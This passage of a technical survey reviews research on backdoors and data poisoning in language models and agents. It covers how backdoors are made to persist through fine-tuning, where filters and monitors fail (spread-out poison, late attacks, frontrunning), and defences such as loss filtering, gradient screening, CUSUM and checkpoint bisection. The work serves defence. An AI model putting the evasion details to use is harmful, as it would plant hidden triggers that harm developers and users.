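Many developers start from a model someone else released and fine-tune it several times. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) follows a backdoored agent through a developer's supervised fine-tuning on clean data and then reinforcement learning. It measures the attack success rate after each stage to identify which one weakens the backdoor. The attacker and the developer use separate sets of tasks, so overlap in their data cannot explain the backdoor's survival.

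*Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (Cui, Han and colleagues, 2026) planted backdoors in three small language models that classified the sentiment of sentences, then fine-tuned the models on clean sentiment data, followed by maths and programming. In the first round of fine-tuning, the ASR of a simple backdoor fell from 100% to 70% in the 0.5-billion-parameter model, from 87% to 4% in the 1-billion model, and from 46% to zero in the 1.5-billion model. The smallest model kept the backdoor best, the opposite of the trend among Hu and colleagues' agents.

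A backdoor designed to persist kept an attack success rate of 99% to 100% in all three models after both rounds. The attacker had made the backdoor's gradient resemble that of the clean task, so that clean training on the task would reinforce the backdoor. The similarity between the two gradients was 0.60, compared with 0.20 for the simple backdoor, on a scale where 1 means identical directions and 0 means unrelated ones.

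By the formula above, even a similarity of 0.20 should have protected the simple backdoor, but it lost 30 percentage points in the smallest model. Cui and colleagues calculated similarity from gradients at the model's final layer, which may not represent the whole network, and similarity can change as training continues. Similarity at one moment is therefore an imperfect guide to whether a backdoor will persist.

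Developers often mix some old data into new training so that the model keeps its earlier skills, but this can also preserve a backdoor. When the team mixed clean sentiment data into the maths and programming round, the largest model's accuracy on sentiment was 88%, and the attack success rate (ASR) of the persistent backdoor stayed at 100%. Without that data, accuracy fell to 81% and the ASR fell to 67%.

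A backdoor can also last because fine-tuning barely changes the part of the model that contains it. *Inject Once Survive Later* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) studied models that control robots from camera images and written instructions. Fine-tuning changed the parts that process images and language 100 to 1,000 times less than the parts most specific to the robot, such as the one that produces its movements. After clean fine-tuning, backdoors confined to the stable parts had an average ASR of 95.3% on one set of simulated tasks, compared with 31.7% for an older attack. On real robots, the figures were 79.8% and 36.6%. ASR here reflects how much the trigger reduces the robot's success at its task, not whether the robot carries out a particular harmful action.

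In both studies, the attacker controlled the model's training before release and could tailor the backdoor to the model. Someone who can only add documents to a pretraining corpus has much less control, so these results do not show that ordinary poisoned data would last as long. They matter most to developers who download a model from a source they cannot verify, because a backdoor built to last may survive any amount of ordinary fine-tuning.

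## What can a defender see while training is under way?

A developer can monitor the loss on each sample, the gradients, the model's activations, the rewards an agent collects, and the behaviour of saved checkpoints. Losses and gradients reveal a backdoor mainly while the model is still learning it. Activations work better once the model has learned it. Reward curves may never show it.

### Why models learn some poison quickly and some slowly

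In *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, Li, Koren and colleagues (2021) trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 with 10% of the images poisoned, once for each of nine backdoor attacks. In every case, the average loss fell much faster on poisoned images than on clean ones during the first few epochs. For six of the attacks, the loss on poisoned images was almost zero after two epochs. This loss fell faster for more effective attacks.

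Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, found the opposite. They fine-tuned a language model with 3 billion parameters on about 5,000 samples, mostly judgements of whether a text was positive or toxic. The 100 poisoned samples trained it to treat any text containing a chosen name as positive. The attack worked on 21.4% of test inputs after two epochs and on 92.8% after ten. Ordinary accuracy rose much sooner and after two epochs was only 4.5 points below its level after ten.

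The two results are consistent because "fast" and "slow" are relative to the clean task. Li and colleagues' network started with random parameters, so it had to learn to recognise cats and lorries, while a simple pattern was enough to predict the poisoned label. Wan and colleagues' model had already learned language, so it needed little training for the clean task. Its poisoned samples also contradicted what it had learned, since the attacker had picked clearly negative texts and labelled them positive.

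The amount of poison matters too. In a linear model trained on squared error, gradient descent learns an independent feature at a rate of about

$$\eta\,\varepsilon\,s^2,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the share of samples that contain the feature and $s$ is its strength. A clean feature of strength 1 that appears in every sample is learned at a rate of $\eta$. A trigger of strength 4 is learned at $1.6\eta$ if it appears in 10% of the samples, as in the image experiment, but at only $0.32\eta$ if it appears in 2%, as in the language experiment. The same trigger can therefore be faster or slower than the clean task. Neural networks are not linear, but Li and colleagues also found that the loss on poisoned images fell faster when there were more of them.

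### Filtering samples by their loss

A defender should check the samples with the lowest loss to find poison the model learns quickly and those with the highest loss to find poison it learns slowly, since a filter for one kind will keep the other.

Anti-Backdoor Learning looks for the fast kind. Simply removing low-loss images early in training does not work well, because some poisoned images still have a high loss, and after about 20 epochs many clean images have a low one. Li and colleagues therefore widen the gap artificially. For the first 20 of 100 epochs, they replace the loss $\ell$ of each image with

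$$\text{sign}(\ell - \gamma)\cdot \ell, \qquad \gamma = 0.5.$$

When an image's loss drops below 0.5, the sign of its loss term flips, so training pushes the loss back up. Clean images stay near the threshold, while poisoned images tend to fall below it because the model learns them quickly. The defender then isolates the 1% of images with the lowest loss and, for the remaining epochs, trains the model to get them wrong while training it normally on the rest.

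If 10% of the images are poisoned, this filter, which isolates 1% of all images, catches at most a tenth of the poisoned ones and wrongly flags at most 1.1% of the clean ones. Unlearning the isolated images was still enough to reduce the average attack success rate (ASR) of ten attacks on CIFAR-10 from 97.7% to 7.7%, because unlearning a few poisoned images breaks the link between trigger and label for all of them. The most resistant attack still succeeded 29.8% of the time. On a clean dataset, every isolated image is a false alarm, but accuracy fell by only 0.7 points. The method is less suited to rare poison, because if only 0.1% of the data is poisoned and the filter isolates 1%, at least nine in ten isolated images must be clean.

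Later methods try to separate the two groups more cleanly. *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (2025) lists several, including one that repeatedly re-sorts the data into clean and poisoned pools and one that gradually reduces false positives. *Two Sides of the Same Coin* (2026) strengthens the backdoor by training on the half of the data with the lowest loss and unlearning the other half. The resulting model has a low loss on even more of the poisoned samples, so the defender can use it to find them before training a separate, clean model.

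After training on the poisoned data for two epochs, Wan and colleagues instead removed the 6.3% of samples with the highest loss. This removed half of the poisoned samples and about 5% of the clean ones. A model retrained on the remaining data had an attack success rate of 35.2%, and its ordinary accuracy was 3 points lower.

The choice of checkpoint made a large difference:

| Model used to measure the loss | Share of data to remove to catch half of the poison |
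|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 22.4% |
| After two epochs | 6.3% |
| After six epochs | 53.2% |

After six epochs, the filter was slightly worse than deleting samples at random, because the model had by then learned the poison too. A defender who does not know when the filter will work can save every sample's loss at several checkpoints and compare them. This takes little extra compute in fine-tuning, but most models train on each document only once in pretraining, so it would require extra passes over the data.

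### When early stopping helps

Early stopping can keep a model from learning poison that it would learn only slowly, provided it has learned enough of its real task by then. In Wan and colleagues' experiment, stopping after two epochs lowered accuracy by 4.5 points. Training for all ten epochs at a tenth of the learning rate was a worse tradeoff, since it lowered accuracy by 8 points and left an attack success rate of 29.9%.

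The developer has to decide when to stop training without knowing whether there is an attack. *Concealed Data Poisoning Attacks on NLP Models* (Wallace, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) found the same slow rise in the attack's strength when a sentiment classifier was poisoned, but the classifier's ordinary accuracy hardly changed. It was 94.8% without poison and 94.7% with it. Accuracy levelled off long before the attack reached full strength. A developer who stops at peak accuracy, as is common, may therefore stop too late, and the accuracy curve doesn't show how much earlier would be safe.

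The accuracy curve can be a warning of an availability attack. In *Poisons that are learned faster are more effective*, Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues (2022) trained an image classifier on 25 poisoned versions of CIFAR-10, mostly with changes too small for people to notice. On one version, accuracy on clean test images peaked at 57.3% and ended at 8.2% after 100 epochs. A developer who saved the best checkpoint, around epoch 8, would have avoided much of the damage. On another version, whose poison the network learned faster, accuracy never rose above 24.5%, so there was no good checkpoint to save. Across all 25 versions, peak accuracy was generally lower when the network learned the poison faster.

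This defence needs validation images that the attacker has not altered. The network fits the poisoned images very well, so accuracy on held-out images from the same poisoned source could keep rising while the model gets worse.

Early stopping does nothing against the fast backdoors in Li and colleagues' experiment, most of which the network had learned after two epochs. It also works poorly when poison is placed at random positions in pretraining data. In Souly and colleagues' experiments, 250 poisoned documents were enough to implant a backdoor but 100 were not, so a developer would have had to skip about 60% of the training to reduce the number of poisoned documents the model saw from 250 to 100.

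### How a backdoor's gradient rises and fades

The gradient of a language model's final layer on one sample shows why the signal is temporary. For each word $t$ of the answer, it contains the term

$$(p_t - e_{y_t})\,h_t^\top,$$

where $p_t$ is the model's predicted probabilities, $e_{y_t}$ has a 1 for the correct word and 0 for all others, and $h_t$ is the model's internal state. When the model predicts the poisoned answer with near certainty, $p_t$ and $e_{y_t}$ are almost equal and the gradient vanishes. The poisoned sample then looks much like any other sample that the model has already learned.

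Hong and colleagues took a trained classifier of clothing pictures and trained it further on data that included 1% backdoor samples. In the early epochs, the poisoned gradients were much larger than the clean ones and pointed in a different direction, but most of the difference was gone by the end of the 20 epochs. When they instead made the poison contradict the clean data, by blending coats into pictures of dresses and keeping the label "dress", the poisoned and clean gradients pointed in opposing directions throughout training. Monitoring gradient direction should therefore reveal mislabelled data for longer than it reveals a backdoor.

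In *Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation Perspective*, Zhao, Hu and Liu (2026) tracked the backdoor signal through 100 rounds of federated training on two 7-billion-parameter language models. All ten participants were honest, but some had unknowingly collected poisoned data. When 10% of the whole training set was poisoned, the attack success rate reached between 93% and nearly 100%.

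They measured how much of each round's combined update $\Delta$ pointed in the backdoor's direction $v$, compared with the rest of the update:

$$\text{BSNR} = \frac{\|\text{Proj}_v(\Delta)\|^2}{\|\Delta - \text{Proj}_v(\Delta)\|^2}.$$

This ratio rose quickly, peaked, and then declined slowly. Early on, the model does not yet give the poisoned answers, so every affected participant pushes it in the same direction. Once the model has learned those answers, the affected participants' updates look almost the same as everyone else's. A defender who starts comparing updates only in the later rounds may find nothing unusual, even though the backdoor is fully in place.

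The peak came earlier when more participants had poisoned data, so widespread poison leaves less time to react. The peak was highest when about half of the participants were affected, because the two groups were then equal in size and the comparison between them was clearest. Zhao, Hu and Liu started with poison already in the data, so their curves show a window near the start of the run. Poison that arrives later should create its own window at that point, probably a clearer one, because clean gradients are smaller by then.

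A defender can't use the ratio as a detector, because finding the direction $v$ requires knowing which participants are affected. The team found it by subtracting the average update of the unaffected participants from that of the affected ones. They also tested three existing defences that don't need this knowledge. Two kept the ASR near zero when fewer than half of the participants had poisoned data, but failed when more did. Excluding an honest participant also means losing all of its clean data.

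### Screening gradients before they reach the model

A developer can calculate each sample's gradient on the starting model instead of waiting for a change during the run. *GradSentry* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) does this before fine-tuning, so the poison's position in the training order doesn't matter.

They calculate the final layer's gradient for one sample and take its 16 largest singular values $\sigma_1, \dots, \sigma_{16}$, which measure how strongly the gradient acts in different directions. With $p_j = \sigma_j / \sum_l \sigma_l$, the sample's score is

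$$\bar H = -\frac{1}{\ln 16}\sum_{j=1}^{16} p_j \ln p_j.$$

The score is close to 0 if one direction dominates and 1 if all are equally strong. Poisoned samples had higher scores, and Zhao and colleagues attribute this to the model having to learn both the normal task and the response to the trigger from them. The method looks for a gap between low and high scores and flags every sample above it.

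They tested it on Llama-2-7B with four question-answering datasets, four attacks and 10% poison, and compared it with two methods that sort samples into clusters. GraCeFul clusters gradients, and CUBE clusters the model's internal activations. The paper reports recall, which is the share of poison found, and the F1 score, which combines recall with the share of flagged samples that really are poisoned. When recall is 100%, the false-alarm rate follows from

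$$\text{false-alarm rate} = \frac{\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}\cdot\frac{2(1-F_1)}{F_1},$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the poisoned share of the data. This gives the following rates, with a slightly longer formula where recall is lower:

| Method | Signal | Poisoned samples found | Clean samples flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GradSentry | Spread of each gradient | 100% | 0.02–0.6% on three datasets, 8–10% on the fourth |
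| GraCeFul | Clusters of gradients | 89–100% | About 0% |
| CUBE | Clusters of activations | 98–100% | 9–48% |

Zhao and colleagues argue that finding every poisoned sample is important because even a few could preserve the backdoor. In their results, though, GraCeFul missed about 11% of the poisoned samples on one dataset, and the finished model's attack success rate was still zero. On that dataset, GraCeFul's fewer false alarms may matter more than GradSentry's perfect recall. When more than half of the data was poisoned, both clustering methods did much worse, while GradSentry still worked.

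Every attack in these tests added the same misleading link to the end of an otherwise normal answer. GradSentry may have detected this odd ending rather than anything common to all backdoors, and backdoors that change the whole answer could produce different gradients. Its performance also depends on the choice of layer. It worked well using the final layer and the automatic threshold, but its F1 score was only 25% using the small add-on modules that many developers train instead of the full model.

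Even a very low false-alarm rate would be too high for pretraining. The training data for Souly and colleagues' largest model contained about one poisoned document per billion tokens. If clean documents average 1,000 tokens, that is about one poisoned document per million clean ones. A detector with a false-alarm rate of 0.02% would then flag about 200 clean documents for every poisoned document in the data.

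Any filter that scores samples one at a time can also miss poison that works only when mixed with clean examples. Clarke and colleagues found this dependence on clean examples in both an image classifier and language models, and they warn that judging examples in isolation can underestimate the effect of the whole dataset.

### Internal activations

Clustering activations works only if the model treats poisoned samples differently from clean ones, which usually requires some training on the poison. This is why CUBE first trains a small model on the suspect data. Activations can therefore still be useful after the gradients have returned to normal.

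Activation-based detection methods work better for some triggers than for others. When Li and colleagues tried two older ones on six attacks, both methods detected the same two attacks well and the other four poorly. The triggers in those four covered the whole image, which probably blurred the difference between clean and poisoned activations.

Knowing the trigger helps a defender find poisoned samples, but the defender still has to inspect many clean ones. Wallace and colleagues ranked training samples by how close their activations were to those of test inputs containing the trigger. To find 42 of the 50 poisoned samples, a person would have had to inspect 1,555 of the 6,970 samples, including about 22% of the clean ones. For defenders who don't know the trigger, they ranked samples by how improbable the text was under another language model. The top 622 included 18 of the 50 poisoned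 samples (36%) and about 9% of the clean ones.

*Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space* (Vyas, Hicks and Mavroudis, 2024) studies backdoored reinforcement learning agents whose triggers blend into the normal picture of the Atari game Breakout. Methods that clean up the agent's observations worked poorly against these triggers, but the policy network's activations still differed clearly when a trigger was present. The paper's detector learns what activations look like in a clean environment and flags unusual ones while the agent acts.

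A developer could run such a detector during training too, but would need a clean environment to calibrate it. The policy also changes as it learns, so activations that were normal at one checkpoint may look unusual at the next. An attack that starts at the first step is the hardest case, because the developer may have no clean period from which to learn what is normal.

### Detecting a drop in reward

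Suppose a developer tests an agent at regular intervals. Its scores vary around a mean $\mu$ with standard deviation $\sigma$, until an attack lowers the mean by $\Delta$. A standard way to detect such a change is the cumulative sum method, or CUSUM. It keeps a running total that rises when scores are low:

$$S_t = \max\left(0,\; S_{t-1} + \frac{\Delta}{\sigma^2}\left(\mu - x_t - \frac{\Delta}{2}\right)\right),$$

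where $x_t$ is the latest score. Before the attack, the total tends to fall back to zero. Afterwards, it grows by $\Delta^2/2\sigma^2$ per check on average. If the alarm goes off when the total reaches $\ln N$, false alarms come about $N$ checks apart or less often, and the delay before a real alarm is roughly

$$\frac{\ln N}{\Delta^2/2\sigma^2} = 2\ln N\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}.$$

With $N = 10{,}000$, a drop of half a standard deviation takes about 74 checks to detect. A drop of a twentieth of a standard deviation takes about 7,400, because a shift ten times smaller takes a hundred times as long. Making false alarms a hundred times rarer adds much less delay, raising the first figure only from 74 checks to 111.

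Averaging several episodes per check reduces the number of checks, but the defender still needs many episodes. For example, averaging 100 episodes per check shrinks the standard deviation to a tenth, so detecting the smaller drop takes 74 checks, or about 7,400 episodes.

The delay makes late attacks harder to catch before training ends. In a run with 100 checks, training will probably end before CUSUM detects a drop of half a standard deviation that begins after check 50. Very early attacks are also hard to detect, because there is no normal level to compare with. A healthy agent's scores also rise as it learns, so the developer needs a reference curve from earlier clean runs. CUSUM works best on attacks that begin once the scores have levelled off, as in the Breakout and Pong experiments. Even then, the replay memory can hide the damage for a while.

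### Why spread-out poison has no change point

CUSUM compares the data before a change with the data after it. If an attacker poisons a share $\varepsilon$ of the data throughout the run, each sample comes from the same mixture,

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,P_{\text{clean}} + \varepsilon\,P_{\text{poison}},$$

whether it arrives at the beginning or at the end. There is no moment at which the data changes, so a method that looks for one has nothing to find. In the Llama experiment, this was also the most effective placement, and Souly and colleagues consider it more plausible in practice than a concentrated block.

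A clean reference run would help in principle, but the shift in average loss can be too small to detect. According to the curve fitted to the Llama results, about 34 poisoned samples shuffled among 100,000 give an ASR of 80%. If the loss on each poisoned sample is one standard deviation above average, the mean loss rises by 0.00034 standard deviations, which is about 0.002 standard deviations of the mean loss for a batch of 32. By the formula above, detecting this would take about 5 million batches, and the run has only about 3,100. Monitoring average loss would not work here, although individual samples may still stand out.

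A more basic limitation is that a backdoor may leave clean reward unchanged. Then $\Delta$ is zero, and any alarm is due to chance. When Ma and colleagues planted backdoors in trained agents, the agents kept an average of 98.7% of their ordinary performance. Even if the backdoor caused the entire 1.3% loss, detecting it would take over 4,000 checks when scores vary by 20% from one check to the next. Clean benchmarks were just as uninformative for the poisoned command-line agents.

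Poisoning can even raise the reward recorded during training. This happens when an attacker gives the agent extra reward for responding to the trigger, or when an opponent loses on purpose. Developers should therefore treat an unexplained rise as suspicious too, and compare the recorded rewards with scores from a separate environment that the attacker cannot influence.

### Filtering rewards as they arrive

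An adaptive attacker can finish before a detector that needs 74 checks can catch it. The best adaptive attack in Zhang and colleagues' five-state chain needed only 13 rounds. But that attack could change each reward by a large amount, and even a single large change is easy to notice.

*Trustworthy AI-Driven Dynamic Hybrid RIS* (Tashman and Cherkaoui, 2026) describes a filter for this situation. The agent controls a surface that reflects radio signals towards receivers. Whenever the agent is doing well, the attacker shrinks its reward or reverses the reward's sign. The filter limits each reward to a fixed range, then discards it if it is more than two standard deviations from the mean of recently accepted rewards. In simulations, the agent kept a higher and steadier data rate with the filter than without it.

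The results do not include detection or false-alarm rates, but one can estimate them for rewards that follow a normal distribution:

| Change to the reward | Share of rewards discarded |
|---|---|
| None (false alarms) | 4.6% |
| Half a standard deviation | 7.3% |
| Two standard deviations | 50% |
| Four standard deviations | 98% |

The filter can catch a reversed reward if rewards are large compared with their normal variation, but it misses most small changes. Its false-alarm rate is also likely to grow, because it calculates the standard deviation only from rewards it has accepted, so each round of discarding narrows the accepted range. For normally distributed rewards, the range stops narrowing when the filter discards about 15% of the clean ones.

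An attack matters most at the start, when the filter takes its first mean and standard deviation from the first ten rewards, which Tashman and Cherkaoui assume are clean. An attacker active from the first step could corrupt this baseline, and the filter might then reject genuine rewards. A patient attacker could also move the mean gradually with changes small enough to pass the filter.

Banihashem, Singla and Radanovic (2021), in *Defense Against Reward Poisoning Attacks in Reinforcement Learning*, propose a defense that doesn't require detecting the attack. They assume that the rewards may be poisoned and calculate a policy with a guaranteed minimum performance under the true rewards. The defender doesn't need to know when the attack happened, but the method covers only attackers who make the smallest changes needed to install their target policy.

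### Testing checkpoints and verifying steps

A developer can also test saved checkpoints directly for unwanted behaviour. In Hu and colleagues' command-line experiments, unpoisoned models never produced the harmful command, so a single occurrence would have been strong evidence of a backdoor. If a tester knows the trigger and it works on 1% of prompts, trying it on 300 different prompts gives a 95% chance of seeing the behaviour at least once. A tester who doesn't know the trigger may find nothing at any checkpoint. Testing similar but wrong triggers can help right after the poisoning, before the model goes back to responding normally to them.

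For agents that compete against others, *PolicyCleanse* (2022) uses reinforcement learning to search for the trigger, which is a set of moves by an opponent that makes the agent misbehave. The paper says the method is sensitive to attackers who adapt to it, but argues that adapting would make their backdoors weaker and easier to notice. The search can find a trigger only if the agent already responds to it, so a clean result on an early checkpoint could give false reassurance.

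*PoTS* (2025) is meant for cases where one party trains a language model for another and might secretly add poisoned samples. A verifier checks the trainer's steps during the run, looking mainly at the model's final layer, instead of checking the model's behaviour. The tests covered backdoors that made models refuse legitimate requests or comply with harmful ones. Such a check would probably not detect poison already in the data both sides had agreed on.

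Spreading out the poison makes it easier for a verifier to catch by checking a sample of training steps. Suppose the verifier checks a random 5% of steps and recognises any altered step among them. In the 10,000-sample Llama run, a block of 100 poisoned samples and the 100 ordinary refusals that went with them takes up 7 steps of 32 samples each, so the verifier has a 30% chance of catching at least one altered step. Shuffling the 100 poisoned samples through the run affects about 86 steps and raises that chance to 99%.

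## How can a defender trace when the poison arrived and limit its effect?

After an alarm, a defender knows what the model does wrong but usually not which data caused it. The search is much easier if the developer has kept checkpoints, the order of the training data and the random seeds. The defender can use the checkpoints to find when the behaviour appeared, and the other records to repeat that part of the run and examine its data.

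### Searching the checkpoints

Suppose a developer saved 64 checkpoints at equal intervals. The model did not misbehave before training, but the last checkpoint does. The developer first tests checkpoint 32. If it misbehaves, the first bad checkpoint is from 1 to 32; otherwise, it is from 33 to 64. Each test halves the number of candidates, so six tests find the first bad checkpoint. The behaviour appeared between that checkpoint and the one before it.

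In a run like Pythia's, with 143,000 batches of 1,024 samples, this narrows the search from 146 million samples to 2.3 million. Repeating that stretch of training takes a 64th of the original computation. If the developer saves a checkpoint after every batch of the repeat, they can find the batch at which the behaviour appeared with 12 more tests.

The method relies on the behaviour staying detectable once it appears. Suppose a backdoor is detectable at checkpoints 10 to 20, fades, and returns at checkpoint 50 because of later poison. Checkpoint 32 looks clean, so the search moves to the second half and never finds the first attack. Unreliable tests cause similar errors. If each test has a 5% chance of missing the behaviour, six tests on affected checkpoints have a 26% chance of at least one miss, which would send the search to the wrong half.

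The behaviour may also appear long after the model trains on the poison. The command-line agents described earlier learned their backdoor from pretraining data, but in most runs it hardly showed until clean supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Searching their checkpoints for when the behaviour first appeared would therefore wrongly point to the SFT data. Giving each checkpoint the same short clean fine-tuning before testing it might reveal the backdoor earlier, but would take six extra training runs.

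Even a perfect search can't isolate poison that is shuffled through the training data, because poisoned samples appear both before and after the step where the attack success rate (ASR) crosses the detection threshold. The defender can still use any poisoned samples found in the interval the search identifies as examples when searching the rest of the data.

### Repeating part of the run

A repeated run should end with almost the same parameters as the original. In *PoTS*, an auditor checks the trainer's work by loading the checkpoint, repeating one step on the declared batch with the same settings and seeds, and measuring the distance between the two sets of parameters.

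Checking only the final layer took as little as a third of the time a training step takes. For three of the four models tested, the distance was noticeably too large when poison made up about 10% of the batch. For a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, this happened only at 50%, unless the auditor also recomputed a few earlier layers.

This shortcut becomes less accurate when the auditor repeats several steps at once, because errors build up while the other layers stay frozen. A defender who wants to repeat thousands of steps has to update the whole model. The auditor also needs the same hardware as the trainer.

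If the parameters differ, someone may have changed the data or the procedure without recording it. If they match and the behaviour reappears, the cause is in the recorded data or was already in the starting checkpoint.

### Finding the poisoned samples

In *Traceback of Data Poisoning Attacks in Neural Networks*, Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues (2021) first tried to estimate the influence of each training sample separately. Against a simple backdoor in a CIFAR-10 classifier, the method's precision and recall were both below 69%. On the larger ImageNet dataset, the calculation had not finished after 15 days on four graphics processors. The researchers attribute the poor accuracy to poisoned samples working as a group, with no single sample contributing much.

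A defender can trace poisoned samples by sorting the training data into clusters by their effect on the model's parameters. If making the model unlearn a cluster doesn't lower its confidence in the attacker's wrong answer, the cluster is clean and the defender rules it out. In tests, repeating this on the remaining data found at least 96.8% of the poisoned samples, and at least 98.4% of the samples it flagged were poisoned.

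Scoring single samples now takes much less computation. Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the Gradient*, processed all 939,343 examples of a fine-tuning dataset in about an hour on eight graphics processors, partly by calculating gradients only for the model's last four blocks. They tested the method on two models that had become broadly harmful after fine-tuning on insecure code, checking whether the gradients of the insecure code resembled those of the models' harmful answers on unrelated subjects. A random insecure example scored higher than a random secure one 86.5% of the time in a Mistral model but only 60.4% of the time in a Qwen model, compared with 50% for guessing.

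Even 86.5% is too low to pick out individual samples in a large dataset. If poisoned samples were equally hard to separate from clean ones, an average of 13.5% of clean samples would rank above a given poisoned one. That would be about 127,000 samples in a dataset of this size, or about 2,000 if the checkpoints had already narrowed the search to 1/64 of the data.

Defenders can compare samples using the model's internal representations instead of gradients. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) planted a backdoor in 5% of 5,000 instruction examples. A representation-based method identified the poisoned examples with nearly 100% precision, while gradient-based methods did poorly because the clean and poisoned examples were so similar.

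Gao, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Beware What You Autocomplete*, traced backdoors in code-completion models without using gradients or checkpoints. Given one harmful completion, a language model describes the unsafe behaviour, a search retrieves the 500 most similar training files, and the language model judges whether each file contains the same behaviour. Among 80,000 clean files and usually 20 poisoned ones, the system missed at most 3% of the poisoned files, while ten older methods missed between 17% and 100%. Removing the flagged files and retraining reduced the attack success rate to 3% or less. Each trace took about 47 seconds and cost $0.33.

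The false-alarm rate was close to zero, but false alarms can still outnumber the poisoned files. In one test, the system flagged 40 of the 80,000 clean files. With only 20 poisoned files in the dataset, about two thirds of the flagged files were clean. That proportion is acceptable for cleaning data but too high for accusing the people who supplied it. An attacker could also report a fabricated completion to get clean files removed, so Gao and colleagues suggest that a person review the reports.

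This kind of search works only if the poison resembles the harmful output. It would probably fail on the number lists that taught a model to answer in German, because the lists contained no German.

In federated learning, the server looks for malicious participants instead of samples. Jia, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning*, save the shared model and the participants' updates in a chosen set of rounds $\Omega$. If the finished model gives input $x$ the wrong label $y$, participant $i$ gets the score

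$$s_i = -\sum_{t\in\Omega}\alpha_t\,\nabla L(x,y;w_t)^\top g_t^{(i)},$$

where $w_t$ is the shared model, $g_t^{(i)}$ the participant's update and $\alpha_t$ the learning rate. The sum includes only the rounds in which the participant took part. A high score means that the updates pushed the model towards the wrong label.

Honest participants with many examples of class $y$ can also score high, so the server calculates a second score with a random input in place of $x$. Such honest participants score high on both, while malicious ones score high mainly on the first. The method can only be applied to rounds the server has saved. If the server saves every tenth round, an attacker who takes part in a single random round has a 90% chance of leaving no record.

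### Tracing poison in an agent's own data

Repeating a run from its log is less informative when the agent gathers its own data. In the greedy bandit from earlier, a false first reward made the learner avoid the better arm, A, forever, so the log contains one visit to A and thousands to B. A defender can restore A's true reward and repeat the updates, but the log doesn't contain the rewards that the learner would then have collected from A.

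Rege (2026), in *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning*, proved that a defender cannot always work out what a sample caused, even if they know how the learner would respond to every possible continuation and how likely each one was in the original run. In one example, the estimate from the log had the wrong sign.

An exception is a bandit in which the learner affects future data only through the actions it chooses, and the probabilities of those choices are known. The defender can then reweight the logged data to represent a different learner, as long as the original had some chance of taking every action the different learner would take. A learner that explores at random meets this condition, unlike a greedy one. In a simulator, the defender can let the corrected agent collect new data.

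In *A Snapshot of Influence*, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025) avoided the problem by analysing one round of proximal policy optimisation (PPO) at a time. The agent's data is fixed within a round, so they could score each record by how well its gradient matched a target, either higher reward or a particular action in a particular state. The most harmful records tended to have badly wrong estimates of how good an action was. Discarding harmful records in every round let agents match the performance of standard training in 20% to 67% fewer rounds.

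*RL-IF* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) followed each record's effects over several rounds, because some records that looked harmful at first turned out to be useful later. Each record also changes the data the agent collects next, but accounting for this feedback hardly mattered over two rounds. The correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.192 with the feedback and 0.191 without it in one simulated robot, and 0.218 either way in another. A method that ignored later training reached correlations of 0.055 and 0.138 for the same two robots.

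Two rounds are too few to rule out the lasting lock-in seen in the bandit, and the correlations are low. The scores were still useful for filtering. The team restored the agent to its state at the start of a window of up to five rounds, removed the worst-scoring records and retrained it on the rest. On average, agents needed 42.8% fewer rounds of new data to match standard training.

Neither team tested an attack, and both filters could favour poisoned records. They score a record by whether it increases the reward the agent expects, which is what a false reward is meant to do. A defender should instead score records by their effect on the unwanted action, or on rewards from an environment the attacker can't reach. Examining the rounds in which the behaviour was still forming also helps, since the scores in *A Snapshot of Influence* were mostly noise once learning had nearly converged.

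### Using the dates of the data

In *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning*, Wang and Feizi (2023) measure an attack by its dates instead of its number of samples. Each sample has a creation date that the attacker cannot falsify. If $t_{\text{first}}$ and $t_{\text{last}}$ are the dates of the first and last poisoned samples and $t_{\text{end}}$ is the end of data collection, then

$$\text{earliness} = t_{\text{end}} - t_{\text{first}} + 1, \qquad \text{duration} = t_{\text{last}} - t_{\text{first}} + 1.$$

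If an attack runs from August to October and data collection continues until December, the attack has an earliness of five months and a duration of three. Neither measure depends on the number of poisoned samples.

Their defence trains a separate classifier on each period's data and lets the latest $k$ classifiers vote. Suppose 12 monthly classifiers label a news headline, ten as politics and two as travel. An attack that began within the last three months can affect only the newest three classifiers. If all three switch from politics to travel, politics still wins by seven votes to five. An attack that began four months ago could produce a tie, so the guarantee covers three months.

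The general condition is that label $y$ is safe if, for every other label $y'$,

$$V_y(\tau) > V_{y'}(\tau) + \tau,$$

where $\tau$ is the attack's earliness, up to $k$, and $V(\tau)$ counts only the votes of classifiers older than the attack. The order of the votes therefore matters. If the two votes for travel came from the newest two classifiers, the guarantee in the example would cover five months, because the attacker would gain nothing by corrupting those two.

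Limits on duration work similarly, but they depend on how many months of data each classifier trains on. If each trains on $n$ months, an attack lasting $\tau$ months can affect $\tau+n-1$ classifiers. In the example, a three-month attack fails when $n=1$ because it can switch only three votes, but succeeds when $n=3$ because it can switch five.

Wang and Feizi tested the defence on 191,939 news headlines from 2012 to 2017. With 24 classifiers, each trained on one month of headlines, it protected a sizeable share of the test headlines against attacks that began as much as 8 to 11 months earlier or lasted as long as 6 to 9 months. Accuracy fell only slightly from a baseline of 54.1%, and the developer had to train only one new classifier a month.

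The classifiers were small additions to a shared language model, and the defender has to trust that model. Training a large language model from scratch on each month's data would be far more expensive. The guarantee also fails against an attacker who keeps poisoning the data for years.

Above all, the defence needs accurate dates. Split-view poisoning makes dates unreliable because an old list of web addresses can lead to content that someone replaced yesterday. The developer has to date the content itself, for instance by recording a cryptographic hash of it when they first see it.

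### Predictable snapshots

In frontrunning, an attacker needs to edit an article only minutes before the site copies it. Suppose moderators take ten minutes on average to revert a bad edit, and are equally likely to do so at any moment. An edit made at a random time in a 30-day cycle has about a 0.02% chance of still being in the article when the site copies it, compared with 90% for an edit made one minute before the copy.

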